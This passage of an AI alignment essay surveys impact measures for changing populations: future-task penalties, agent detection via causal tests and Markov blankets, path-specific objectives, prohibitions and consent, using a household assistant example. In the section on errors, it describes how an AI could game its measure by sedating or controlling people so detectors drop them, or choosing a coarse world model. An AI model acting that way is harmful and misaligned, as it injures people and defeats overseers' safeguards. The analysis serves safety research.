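Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that real lives don't take place in two stages, but they think the assumption is reasonable for a household robot that works while the residents are out. They also note that if the others' prospects are negative, the AI may put off finishing its task so that it never has to count them. They prove that this doesn't happen if every step of the task has a negative reward, there is no discounting and some policy is sure to finish. They leave open where a realistic distribution would come from and how to compare people whose rewards are on different scales.

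*Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, applies a similar idea to planning. Their method penalizes a plan for each goal that another agent could have achieved before the plan was carried out but can't achieve afterward. Each goal can be weighted by the probability that a given agent acts next and has that goal, which helps when, for example, you don't know which roommate will use the kitchen after you. In one test, a truck leaking oil made all three of the goals that a beaver and a raccoon might have had unachievable. A plan that took those goals into account made only one unachievable, but took 38 seconds to compute instead of half a second.

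The method starts from a fixed list of agents and counts only goals achievable at the start. If the model lets Cara act only after her birth, a plan made before then can spoil her prospects without penalty.

### The AI's own future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, avoid modeling other people by asking what the AI itself could still do if someone gave it another task. Each possible future task $i$ is to reach some state $g_i$. If the AI would need $n$ steps to get there, the task is worth $\gamma^n$. The extra reward is

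$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s).$$

Here $V_i(s)$ is the expected value of task $i$ from state $s$, $F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$, and $\beta$ is the weight of future tasks. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that, which treats $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the current task stops at any step.

On its own, this reward encourages interference, such as taking the customer's sushi in case a later task involves it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary second AI that starts from the baseline state, and give credit for a task only when both AIs have completed it. If nothing is random, the real AI gets the smaller of the two AIs' values for the task, so it gains nothing by preserving sushi that the customer would have eaten anyway.

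In their grid worlds, an AI that computed the reward exactly always took the sushi without this filter and never took it with the filter. It also avoided every side effect in the three other environments where exact computation was feasible. A neural network that approximated the reward was less reliable. It reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 incidents per episode, and in the largest puzzle it still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an AI without the extra reward.

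The filter uses the initial inaction baseline, for which Krakovna and colleagues give a good reason. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the robot has no reason to close the door. The initial baseline gives it a reason, because in that baseline the robot stays at home and the vase survives.

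But the initial baseline also leaves out any child the assistant helped bring into the world, as it did with Cara. A designer who wants the AI both to close doors and to protect children born later may need the initial baseline to measure a plan's effects and a more recent one to decide who counts.

The future-tasks measure requires a list of states, though not a list of people. Krakovna and colleagues make every state equally likely as a goal, so $F(i) = 1/|S|$. If the number of people has no limit, neither does the number of states, and infinitely many states can't all have the same positive probability. The designer can set a limit, which leads back to a padded model, or choose unequal weights, which means deciding how much futures with more people should count.

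The measure also covers only what the AI can do. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that, without discounting, the basic future-task reward is a special case of their own reward in which the later agent is the AI itself. If the AI can use the stairs and Ben no longer can, the measure misses his loss. Using Ben's abilities instead of the AI's would reveal it, but would again raise the question of whose abilities to include.

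### Representation and valuation

A padded model and a state-dependent one can make the same predictions, so switching between them can't determine how bad a death is, but it can accidentally change the penalty. A sum over all slots includes Ben after he dies, while a sum over $N(s)$ leaves him out. If empty slots score zero, that difference alone turns his death from a loss into a gain under Heitzig and Potham's aggregate. To prevent this, the designer must explicitly choose a score for absent people and use it in both models.

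A changing model settles several questions of fact, including who is present, what each person can do and which program came from whose brain. If the model gets these facts wrong, no choice of scores will reliably fix the measure. But people who agree on the facts can still disagree about the penalty. If Ben's body dies a month after a nondestructive scan, for example, the record has a "same body" link that ends when the body dies and a "scanned from" link to a program that is still running. The penalty is 2 bits if only a "same body" link preserves a person, and zero if a "scanned from" link can too.

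The representation must be detailed enough to express both views. If the designer had used one label, "continues", for both surviving in a body and being scanned, that would have built one view into the model, and adjusting the scores later could not change it.

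## Finding agents in a world model instead of listing them

A model with a changing list of agents still needs a rule for who belongs on the list. An AI's world model may contain only camera pixels, sensor readings or the positions of particles, and nothing that marks Cara as a person. Researchers have tried to find agents in such models by looking for systems that would act differently if their actions had different consequences, for boundaries between an inside and an outside, and for patterns that hold together over space and time. These methods look for agents or living things of any kind, but an impact measure should protect people and not thermostats.

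### Systems that would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as anything that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A plumber and a rock of the right size can both stop the water in a pipe, but only the plumber is an agent by this definition, because only the plumber would do something else if the pipe were wider.

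Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time, and choosing left 30%. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse can learn this, it will start choosing left.

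The model has three variables: the mouse's choice, its position and its reward, which is whether it gets the cheese. Each variable also has a mechanism, which is the rule that produces it from its causes. The choice depends on the mouse's policy, the position on how slippery the ice is, and the reward on where the cheese tends to be. The experimenter changes these mechanisms instead of single outcomes, because the mouse can adapt only to a lasting change that it knows about.

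1. Take two variables or mechanisms, hold everything else fixed and vary one of them. If the other changes, draw an arrow between them. Repeat this for every pair. For the mouse, arrows run to the policy from the ice and from the cheese's location.
2. Check which arrows remain when an outcome no longer affects anything else. If the mouse's position has no effect on whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops caring about the ice, so position is only a means. It still responds to the cheese's location.
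3. Cut the choice off from its own effects. If the policy still responds to a mechanism, it isn't responding for the sake of the consequences, and the arrow doesn't count.
4. Wherever an arrow is left, label the variable at its head a decision and the one at its tail a goal. Decisions and goals that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right agents under strong assumptions. Agents must always respond in the best possible way, which real people don't always do, and must break ties in a fixed order. Their decisions must affect something they value, and no two agents may share a goal. Only decisions may respond to other mechanisms for the sake of consequences, and the experimenter must be able to impose any deterministic rule on any variable. Under weaker conditions, the procedure can still find decisions, but it may also mislabel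 other things as decisions.

An installed thermostat fails the test because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built a different thermostat for such a heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. A company that would change its prices if customers reacted differently passes the test on its own.

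The test suits adults, because an experimenter can tell them that the consequences have changed. Nobody can explain this to Cara when she is newborn, so if she doesn't adapt, she may not have noticed the change. A corpse correctly fails the test. Ann passes again once she has recovered from her surgery, although the test doesn't show that she is the same agent as before. Ben's upload passes if it can still learn, but a program that only replays stored responses fails.

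Shared goals cause a different error. When Kenton and colleagues apply the procedure to a robot that pursues the same goal as the human it assists, the procedure merges the two into one agent. It would also merge copies of Ben that work towards the same outcome. The procedure also misses agents whose choices have no effect on what they value. This is a serious fault in an impact measure, because if an assistant permanently stopped Ann from affecting anything she cares about, the procedure would no longer count her as an agent.

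The agents the procedure finds depend on which variables the modeler includes. If the model leaves out a decision, the procedure labels that decision's effects as decisions. For example, if a model leaves out Ann's choices but includes the steering of her car, the procedure could label the steering as the decision. The level of detail also matters, because a learning system with one part that acts and another that rates the actions counts as two agents in a detailed model and one in a coarser model.

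*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) uses similar experiments for a different purpose. Its algorithm mixes two interventions in varying proportions, finds the proportion at which an agent's best decision changes, and uses this to infer how the agent's surroundings behave. That may help to establish what Ann's actions can achieve, but somebody has to identify her as an agent first.

Testing real people would mean changing the consequences of their actions to see what they do, which is itself an impact. An AI could run these experiments inside its world model instead, but the results would be only as good as its model of the people.

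### Boundaries and leaks

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates one part of a system from the rest. Anyone who knows the values of these variables can learn nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. A person's blanket might consist of the states of their skin, senses and muscles.

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) uses an approximate version of this idea to define living systems. It also lists impact measures among eight problems that a better account of boundaries should help with. The state of the world at time $t$ has four parts: the inside $V_t$, the active boundary $A_t$, the passive boundary $P_t$ and the environment $E_t$. The inside mainly controls the active boundary, and the environment mainly controls the passive one. In stochastic game terms, the possible values of $A_t$ form an action set, and those of $P_t$ form a perception set. If an implant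 lets Ann sense magnetic north, a new search for her boundary could find the new inputs even if nobody had listed them in advance.

Two quantities measure how much leaks through:

$$\text{infiltration} = \mathrm{MI}(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1};\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t),$$

$$\text{exfiltration} = \mathrm{MI}(P_{t+1}, E_{t+1};\, V_t \mid A_t, P_t, E_t).$$

Infiltration is how much the environment reveals about what Ann will do and think next, beyond what her present state and senses reveal. If a whistling kettle affects her only through her ears, it adds no infiltration. If an electrode makes her sit or stand each minute according to a coin toss outside her body, and she can't sense the toss, infiltration is 1 bit a minute. Exfiltration measures information leaking in the other direction, as when a scanner reads her thoughts before she acts on them.

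A clear boundary isn't enough to make something an agent. *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* points out that a rock has a boundary that usually lasts longer than a living being's. A commenter replies that a hammer blow destroys a rock but only injures a person. Surviving a blow would be a poor test of whether a premature baby belongs on the list of agents, because the baby is so fragile.

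Critch also requires the system to make decisions that keep it going. A decision rule predicts $V_{t+1}$ and $A_{t+1}$ from $V_t$, $A_t$ and $P_t$, and it must stay accurate over time, which is impossible if the system lets its own boundary collapse. But a rule that predicts no change describes a rock very accurately, so the condition excludes rocks only if the designer can say what counts as a decision.

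This account also distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. When two paramecia open up to exchange DNA, each acts according to its own decision rule, so Critch sees no violation. By the same reasoning, a surgeon who operates with Ann's consent crosses her boundary without violating it. Heitzig and Potham's measure lacks this distinction because it treats consent as just one more option.

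An argument by Sam Eisenstat shows why these boundaries are hard to draw in physical space. A detailed model of a house might have one variable for the contents of each place at each moment. Suppose Ann will go to the kitchen if she hears the kettle and to the garden if she doesn't. A minute from now, the kitchen variables will describe either Ann or an empty floor. A blanket must contain the same variables in both cases, so it either misses Ann in one of them or treats empty floor as part of her. The modeler could use a single variable for Ann wherever she goes, but only after finding her some other way.

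One reply is that a blanket can consist of quantities computed from the model's original variables, rather than the variables themselves. An example is the temperature of Ann's skin, wherever her skin is. Knowing that temperature doesn't reveal where she is, so the definition isn't circular. Defenders of the objection accepted this and now limit the objection to blankets that have to fit a causal model in a simple way. But Critch needs causes and effects to tell actions from perceptions, and a complicated quantity computed from the whole house may have no clear place among them. A possible remedy is to build a simpler causal model of large objects and check that interventions in it match interventions in the detailed one.

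Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, looked for blankets in data from simulated agents. The program drops variables that hardly change, groups the rest by mutual information and checks whether each group has a blanket with only a small leak. If the check fails, it tries again with fewer groups. The program soon merged agents that interacted, as well as solar panels that all responded to the sun in the same way. Ann and Ben might show up as one agent because they live together, and the first step might drop a person under anesthesia. The method also needs a lot of data, so a birth or an operation during the recording could spoil the result.

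Even a search that worked would find too many boundaries. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, Clark (2017) argues that a living thing's boundary is neither unique nor fixed. Cells have Markov blankets, and so do the organs and bodies that contain them. Clark repeats an estimate that up to 90% of the cells in a human body are microbes, and each of these has its own blanket. A blind person's cane can be inside their boundary while they use it, but is outside once they lose it. If an assistant hides the cane, the designer's choice of boundary determines whether that counts as changing a person or moving an object. For Clark, that choice depends on what we want to explain.

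Boundaries also change over a lifetime. Clark's subtitle includes the phrase "metamorphic minds", and the paper opens with a song about a caterpillar that will one day wake with wings. A detector designed to find one stable boundary would classify the change from caterpillar to butterfly as a death and a birth, and might classify Ann's surgery the same way if it changed her enough.

In *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues doubt that Markov blankets can settle where a living thing ends. They distinguish Pearl blankets, which are features of a statistical model, from Friston blankets, which followers of the neuroscientist Karl Friston take to be physical boundaries. The established mathematics covers only Pearl blankets. Using a blanket to mark the edge of an organism requires further assumptions about the world, and they argue that the conclusion then rests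 mostly on those assumptions. A designer who finds a blanket in an AI's world model has learned about the model, but still needs a reason to treat what is inside the blanket as a person.

The results for the household are mixed. A corpse keeps its skin for a while but does nothing to maintain it, so it fails Critch's full definition. Ann's boundary is open during surgery and closes again afterward. An upload has a good boundary as long as nobody edits its memory directly. Each edit is infiltration, so the uploads that operators interfere with most are the most likely to fail.

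Cara is harder to place. A comment on Critch's post asks whether a child has full boundaries at 10, 15 or 20, and how to treat a dying person who loses agency over several years. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) measures the strength of a blanket on a scale from 0 to 1, which would avoid a sudden jump at birth. But if a designer used this strength to weight people's losses, a newborn with a weak boundary would get less protection than her parents.

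### Patterns in space and time

Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, does not assume that an agent always occupies the same variables. Biehl models the world as many variables that change in steps according to fixed probabilities. One example is the Game of Life, a grid whose cells turn black or white according to simple rules. A glider is a small shape that moves across this grid, and after a few steps it occupies none of its original cells. Living organisms similarly replace their molecules.

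Biehl therefore defines an entity as a pattern, meaning particular values at particular places and times. Ann walking to the kitchen in one possible history and Ann walking to the garden in another are different patterns. This definition avoids Eisenstat's problem and the need to find objects at each moment and then match them across moments, which often fails when entities appear, collide or vanish. Biehl thinks Friston's version of blankets has this weakness too.

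Most patterns aren't entities, such as half a monkey together with part of a tree. Biehl's test is whether every part of a pattern makes the other parts more probable. For a pattern $x$, the measure is

$$\iota(x) = \min_{\pi} \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{\prod_{b \in \pi} p(x_b)},$$

where $\pi$ is a way of dividing the pattern into two or more parts $x_b$. The pattern is an entity if $\iota(x)$ is positive. Suppose the left half of a soap bubble occurs with probability 0.1, the right half also with 0.1, and both together with 0.08. If they were independent, they would occur together with probability 0.01, so this division gives $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Two unrelated objects would give 0.

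The calculation is infeasible for anything as large as a person because the number of ways to divide a pattern grows so quickly with its size. A pattern of 10 variables can be divided in more than 100,000 ways, and a pattern of 20 in about 52 trillion. Biehl's worked examples use two binary variables that change over a few time steps.

Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, define what such entities do and notice.

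- Ann acts if some other possible history contains an entity that occupies the same places as she does now, in exactly the same surroundings, but is different at the next moment. The difference may be in which places the two entities occupy or only in what those places contain.
- To find her perceptions, fix her past up to now and consider every possible state of her surroundings. Two states belong to the same perception if they give the same probabilities for what she will be like next.

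If Ann goes blind, a lit room and a dark room may have the same effect on her and so become one perception. Her perception set then shrinks without anyone rewriting it. The definition also compares entities that have the same past, so it can match people between the actual world and the baseline if they were alive when the two separated, as the "same body" links in a record of descent can.

Biehl and Polani can define an entity's perceptions uniquely only if two different entities with the same past never both exist in one history. A nondestructive upload violates this condition, because Ben's body and the program share a past up to the scan and both exist afterward. The designer could restore the condition by starting a new entity at the scan, but this would build in the view that the program isn't a continuation of Ben.

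A stranger consequence of the definition of action is that Ann never acts if her body follows deterministic rules and the assistant always has a complete, up-to-date scan of it. Her surroundings are everything outside her, including the assistant's memory, so no two histories can have the same surroundings but a different Ann. For the same reason, two exact copies of Ben that always receive the same inputs would never act, because each is part of the other's surroundings.

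Cara passes the test for entities because a baby's arm makes the rest of a baby much more probable, but a fresh corpse passes too. Ann before surgery and Ann after it probably form one pattern, because each stage makes the other more likely. Ben's brain and the program that technicians made from it probably form one pattern for the same reason, so the test doesn't show whether he survived the upload. Biehl accepts that soap bubbles are entities and leaves the task of separating them from agents to a future definition of goal-directedness. The thesis also leaves out birth, death, growth and replication.

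### Errors and how an AI could exploit them

| Case | Would it act differently? | Does it have a boundary? | Is it a pattern? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | Not alone, but yes together with its designers | Yes, but it does nothing to maintain it | Yes |
| Company | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Newborn | Unclear unless the tester finds something she can adapt to | Yes, but perhaps a weak one | Yes |
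| Person under anesthesia | No | Yes, but with hardly any actions | Yes |

The effect of a detection error depends on the measure. Suppose a detector lists a thermostat as a person with 1 bit of power, alongside Ann and Ben with 2 bits each. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate $P$, with $\xi = 1$, then falls from 1 to 0. Doubling both Ann's and Ben's options would raise it to 0.42. Discarding the thermostat would raise it to 1 if the designer removes discarded objects from the list, so the assistant would score higher by discarding the thermostat than by helping Ann and Ben.

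A false entry does less damage under the penalty $L$, which adds up each individual's loss. The assistant incurs a penalty of 1 bit for disconnecting the thermostat, which is a nuisance but does little harm. Leaving Cara off the list is far worse, because the assistant could then do anything to her without a penalty. Under $L$, a designer should therefore include doubtful cases.

An AI can also cause errors on purpose, for example by covering a camera or by changing the people themselves. Sedating Ann makes her fail the causal test. If the detector drops anyone whose infiltration exceeds half a bit a minute, the electrode that controls when she sits and stands takes her off the list. The measure may penalize the assistant for the first intrusion, but not for anything it does to her afterward. An AI that builds its own world model could achieve something similar by choosing a coarse one in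 which Ann and Ben are a single agent.

The designer could keep everyone on the list once the detector has found them, and remove a person only after other people have confirmed the death. This protects Ann while she is unconscious, but not a child whom the assistant has hidden from the detector since birth. A detector trained on labeled examples of people would probably classify thermostats and infants better than any of the definitions, but nobody has examples of uploads yet.

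Descent seems a better basis for the list. Someone supplies the names of the people alive at the start, and the model adds every child of a listed person and every program made by scanning one, whether or not they pass a test. This covers infants and unconscious people and leaves out thermostats and companies. It also leaves out any artificial mind that wasn't copied from a person, even one that deserves protection, and somebody still has to notice each birth or scan. The detectors would only have to identify what each listed person can do and perceive. An error in this step could still hide a loss, but it wouldn't remove the person from the list.

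## Keeping population changes out of the AI's reasons for acting

Even with a correct list of people, the designer still has to decide how much a birth or a death counts. The designer could avoid that decision by building an AI that gains nothing by causing or preventing either. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a general method for removing an AI's incentive to use some part of the world as a means to an end.

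### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" if a reward for it is hard to specify and changing it on purpose can easily do harm. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs, which a designer may have no acceptable way to rank. Births seem to fit too, because they cause problems for every scoring rule.

The method uses a causal influence diagram, which shows the AI's decision, its score and the other relevant variables, with arrows from causes to effects. Under the test in *Agent Incentives* (2021), the AI can have an incentive to control a variable as a means to a higher score only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that variable, to the score.

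In the example that Farquhar and colleagues use, an AI wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. Going the long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the AI can push that person into a river:

$$\text{push} \to \text{person in the river} \to \text{short way clear} \to 10 \text{ points}.$$

The method breaks this chain at its first arrow.

1. Mark the person's position as delicate.
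2. Choose a default action and predict where the person would be if the AI took it. Here the person would still be on the path.
3. Predict the score of each possible action as if the person were in that position whatever the AI did. Let everything else respond to the action as usual.
4. Take the action with the highest predicted score.

An ordinary AI maximizes the expected value of $U(a, Z_a)$, where $Z_a$ stands for the delicate variables after action $a$. An AI with a path-specific objective maximizes the expected value of $U(a, Z_{\bar a})$, where $\bar a$ is the default action. Since $Z_{\bar a}$ is the same for every $a$, the AI can't raise its score by changing the delicate variables.

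In the experiment, the ordinary AI pushed the person and scored 10, while the AI with the path-specific objective went the long way and scored 1. When Farquhar and colleagues made the second AI act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. Once the person was in the river, it took the short way. It averaged 1.43 points. Its objective gave it no reason to help the person out of the river.

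They suggest three ways to predict the delicate variables. The most principled is to simulate what would happen if the AI followed a trusted policy. A designer can also use a rule for how the variables normally change, or freeze them at their current values. They tried all three in a simulated recommender system with 10 types of users and 10 types of articles, where users become more interested in whatever they see. When users' interests were marked as delicate, each version slowed their drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But the interests still drifted, as they did even when a program picked articles at random.

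The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variables are also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them rarely do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box that opens when you press the right spots but stays shut even if you use it as a mallet.

### Cara as a delicate variable

Farquhar and colleagues don't discuss births or deaths, so the following applies their method to the household. The delicate variables are the list of people and each person's action and perception sets. Everything else, such as money and furniture, responds to the assistant's actions as usual.

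Suppose Ann has paid for fertility treatment, and the assistant can keep or cancel the appointment. An assistant that maximizes Heitzig and Potham's aggregate $P$, with $\xi = 1$, would ordinarily cancel, because Cara's birth at 3 bits lowers $P$ from 1 to 0.68.

Now suppose keeping the appointment is the default. The assistant scores both actions as if Cara will be born, so both score 0.68 and it has no reason to cancel. The same holds if her crying or her parents' lost sleep would lower the score, because those effects happen only if she is born. Even if the assistant maximized the total instead, which rises with every birth, it would have no reason to press Ann to have more children. The designer doesn't need to choose a critical level or a score for people who don't exist.

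However, marking whole action sets as delicate goes too far. If action sets depend on the state, locking the front door removes "go out" from Ann's set. If that set is delicate, the assistant scores a locked house as if she could still leave, so the measure no longer protects her from imprisonment. The designer should mark only abilities that belong to Ann herself, such as walking and seeing. If her way of making decisions is also marked as delicate, the assistant no longer benefits from operating on her to make her more rational.

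The default also affects the assistant's other plans. If the designer freezes today's list, the assistant plans as though no baby is coming and may rent out the nursery. If the default is that the treatment goes ahead, the assistant may furnish the nursery even after it has canceled the appointment.

### Having no reason to take care

Suppose canceling the appointment also brings a refund, which would raise Ann's and Ben's power by 0.1 bits each. The refund doesn't depend on whether Cara exists, so the assistant counts it. With Cara on the list either way, canceling scores 0.76 and keeping the appointment scores 0.68, so the assistant cancels. Her birth now counts neither for nor against the appointment, so a small refund is enough to make the assistant prevent her birth.

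Indifference to deaths is worse. Suppose checking Ben's pill box removes a 1% risk of a fatal mistake, but the time it takes lowers the assistant's score by 0.01 points. Under the penalty $L$, at 1 point per bit, that risk lowers the score by 0.02 points, so the assistant checks the box. If Ben's survival is delicate, the assistant scores both choices as if he will live and skips the check.

MacAskill and Mogensen describe a case where you get $1 for rolling a pair of magic dice. A low roll saves somebody's life and a high roll kills somebody. They think that, on standard non-consequentialist views, you clearly shouldn't roll. An AI that treats deaths as delicate would roll them for the dollar.

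How much this matters depends on how stable each variable is. Ann's abilities are fairly stable because a household assistant is unlikely to change them by accident. Ben's survival is not stable if the assistant sorts his pills and drives the car, since a mistake in either task could kill him.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, recommends path-specific objectives when the worry is that an AI will intentionally manipulate something. An impact measure is more suitable when designers know how a variable should behave and want the AI to protect it from any change. The measure gives the AI a reason to control the variable. Most people would want an assistant to have such a reason for deaths, but probably not for births. A designer could therefore treat only the occurrence of births as delicate and keep a penalty for deaths and injuries. Cara's abilities should not be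 delicate in this design, or the assistant would have no reason to avoid spilling a solvent that harms her before birth.

### What the causal model has to contain

Carey notes that these methods require a known causal diagram, and that a fixed diagram may not describe the world at all. A tree of possible histories may be more suitable. For example, if Cara is born in only some histories, only those histories have variables for what she does. A padded model would keep the diagram fixed, but it would have all the drawbacks of padding.

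The result also depends on how the designer draws the diagram. Suppose Ben is an upload and the assistant needs disk space. In one diagram, deleting him ends his existence, and his absence frees the space. His existence is a delicate variable on the path to the freed space, so the method removes the incentive to delete him. In a more detailed diagram, deleting his file frees the space and separately ends his existence. The incentive to delete the file remains, and Ben's death is a side effect.

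Carey, Langlois and colleagues warned in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) that another variable may also serve as a proxy for the delicate one. In an example from Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a game matches new players against stronger opponents who wield an expensive mace. Losing makes players value the mace more and also teaches them how to use one. The designer tells the AI to predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the mace hadn't changed. But opinion and skill always change together, so the AI may have learned to predict purchases from skill alone. If so, it will keep promoting the mace.

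Something similar could happen with Cara. If fertility appointments, babies and extra laundry always occur together in the assistant's data, it may learn that appointments cause laundry. It would then cancel the appointment to keep the laundry down, even though it assumes that Cara will be born. Experiments alone can't fully correct such errors. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify path-specific effects over more than one step without further assumptions, although a designer can compute the effects in a simulation.

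Shortening the AI's planning horizon removes some incentives without marking any variables. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that rewards each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval. An AI trained this way has no incentive to control later states, by the same diagram test. For example, an assistant would gain nothing directly from preventing a birth nine months away. But if the overseer preferred households without children, the assistant could still learn to prevent births to win approval.

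### A flat prohibition

A designer could instead forbid the assistant from causing deaths or altering brains, whatever the benefit. This requires no power scores, but it requires a definition of "cause". D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, points out that virtually every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so a ban on all risk would leave the assistant unable to act. Banning only risks above a threshold would let it act, but any threshold is arbitrary, and small risks add up. If the assistant performs 10,000 acts, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of killing somebody, the chance of at least one death is 63%.

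Counting only acts that raise an identifiable person's risk of death might be better. The philosopher Unruh gives a similar reply to the paralysis argument, which D'Alessandro endorses. Unruh holds that if an act raises nobody's risk beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. Moving one of Ann's errands may change who is conceived and who dies in a car crash decades later, but it need not raise anyone's risk now. Helping Ann conceive Cara wouldn't count as causing Cara's eventual death either, though the designer would still have to allow for the risk that pregnancy poses to Ann.

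A general ban on harm could rule out creating people. D'Alessandro describes the argument that every life contains some pain, so if harms count for much more than benefits, creating a person is wrong unless the good in that life vastly outweighs the bad. An AI that accepted this might disable people now to stop them from using it to create many more people later. The designer could reduce this danger by applying the ban to each act separately, instead of asking the AI to minimize its violations over time.

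The narrower ban still gives bad results for Ann, because it forbids the assistant from arranging brain surgery she has asked for. Suppose she is unconscious with bleeding in her brain, and an operation would cut her risk of death from 80% to 5%. The part of the ban about deaths allows the operation, but the part about brains forbids it. The designer could make an exception for emergencies, but would then have to decide how large a benefit justifies how large a change.

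### Consent

Another rule allows these changes if the person concerned agrees. Ann can then have the surgery she wants, and because she decides whether it's worth it, the designer doesn't have to compare her power across two different sets of abilities.

She can't agree while she is unconscious, so a strict consent rule would also block the emergency operation. The designer could accept instructions she wrote earlier, let Ben decide, or have the assistant predict what she would say. A prediction should use her wishes from before the emergency, because the operation might change what she approves of.

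If the assistant gains from Ann's surgery, it also has a reason to persuade her to agree. Treating her answer as delicate would remove that reason. Carey describes a similar design for shutdown, called causal indifference, in which the AI gains nothing by influencing the human's instruction. The AI has a reason to prepare for whatever instruction comes, but no reason to keep the human properly informed. Ann's assistant would likewise have no reason to tell her about the risks of surgery.

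Nobody can consent to being born, so a strict consent rule forbids every birth. If the parents' consent is enough, Ann and Ben can decide whether to have Cara, but the designer must limit what else they can agree to on her behalf, or they could authorize a procedure that permanently reduced her abilities. Copying Ben into a program is an easier case. The program shares his memories and wishes up to the scan, so his consent is better evidence of what it would have accepted, although he may not have expected to wake up on a server.

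| Case | Path-specific objective | Flat prohibition | Consent rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surgery Ann asks for | No reason for or against changing her | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Emergency brain surgery | No reason for or against saving her | Forbidden without an exception | Forbidden unless she agreed earlier or someone can decide for her |
| Cara's conception | No reason for or against her birth | Allowed if the risk to Ann is acceptable | Allowed only if her parents' consent is enough |

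### When every option changes the population

These rules work best when the assistant can leave the population alone. Suppose Ann and Ben ask it to choose between the appointment that leads to Cara and the later one that leads to Dora, who would have more power than Cara. If the list and the child's abilities are delicate, the assistant chooses whichever appointment is cheaper. The prohibition allows both appointments if they are equally safe for Ann. Ann and Ben's consent also covers both. The assistant has no reason to prefer Dora unless it can compare outcomes that contain different people.

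Some choices involve deaths whatever the AI does. D'Alessandro imagines a forced choice between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction. A ban with a risk threshold forbids both, so it gives no basis for choosing the smaller disaster. The designer could tell the AI to cause as few deaths as possible when every option is forbidden. But the AI would then have to add up a total over people again, and the designer would again have to decide whether deleting one of a million copies of Ben counts as a death.

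The problem is greater for an AI that divides a health budget between heart surgery and fertility treatment. Every budget affects who dies and who is born, even if it's the same as last year's. With last year's budget as the default, a path-specific objective evaluates each new budget as if births and deaths stayed at the levels last year's would produce. The AI might then close a heart clinic to save on parking, because the extra deaths wouldn't count against the closure. A consent rule doesn't help either, because patients want different budgets and the AI can't ask future children. The AI could leave the decision to elected officials, but if they asked which budget it recommended, it would still need a way to weigh deaths against births.
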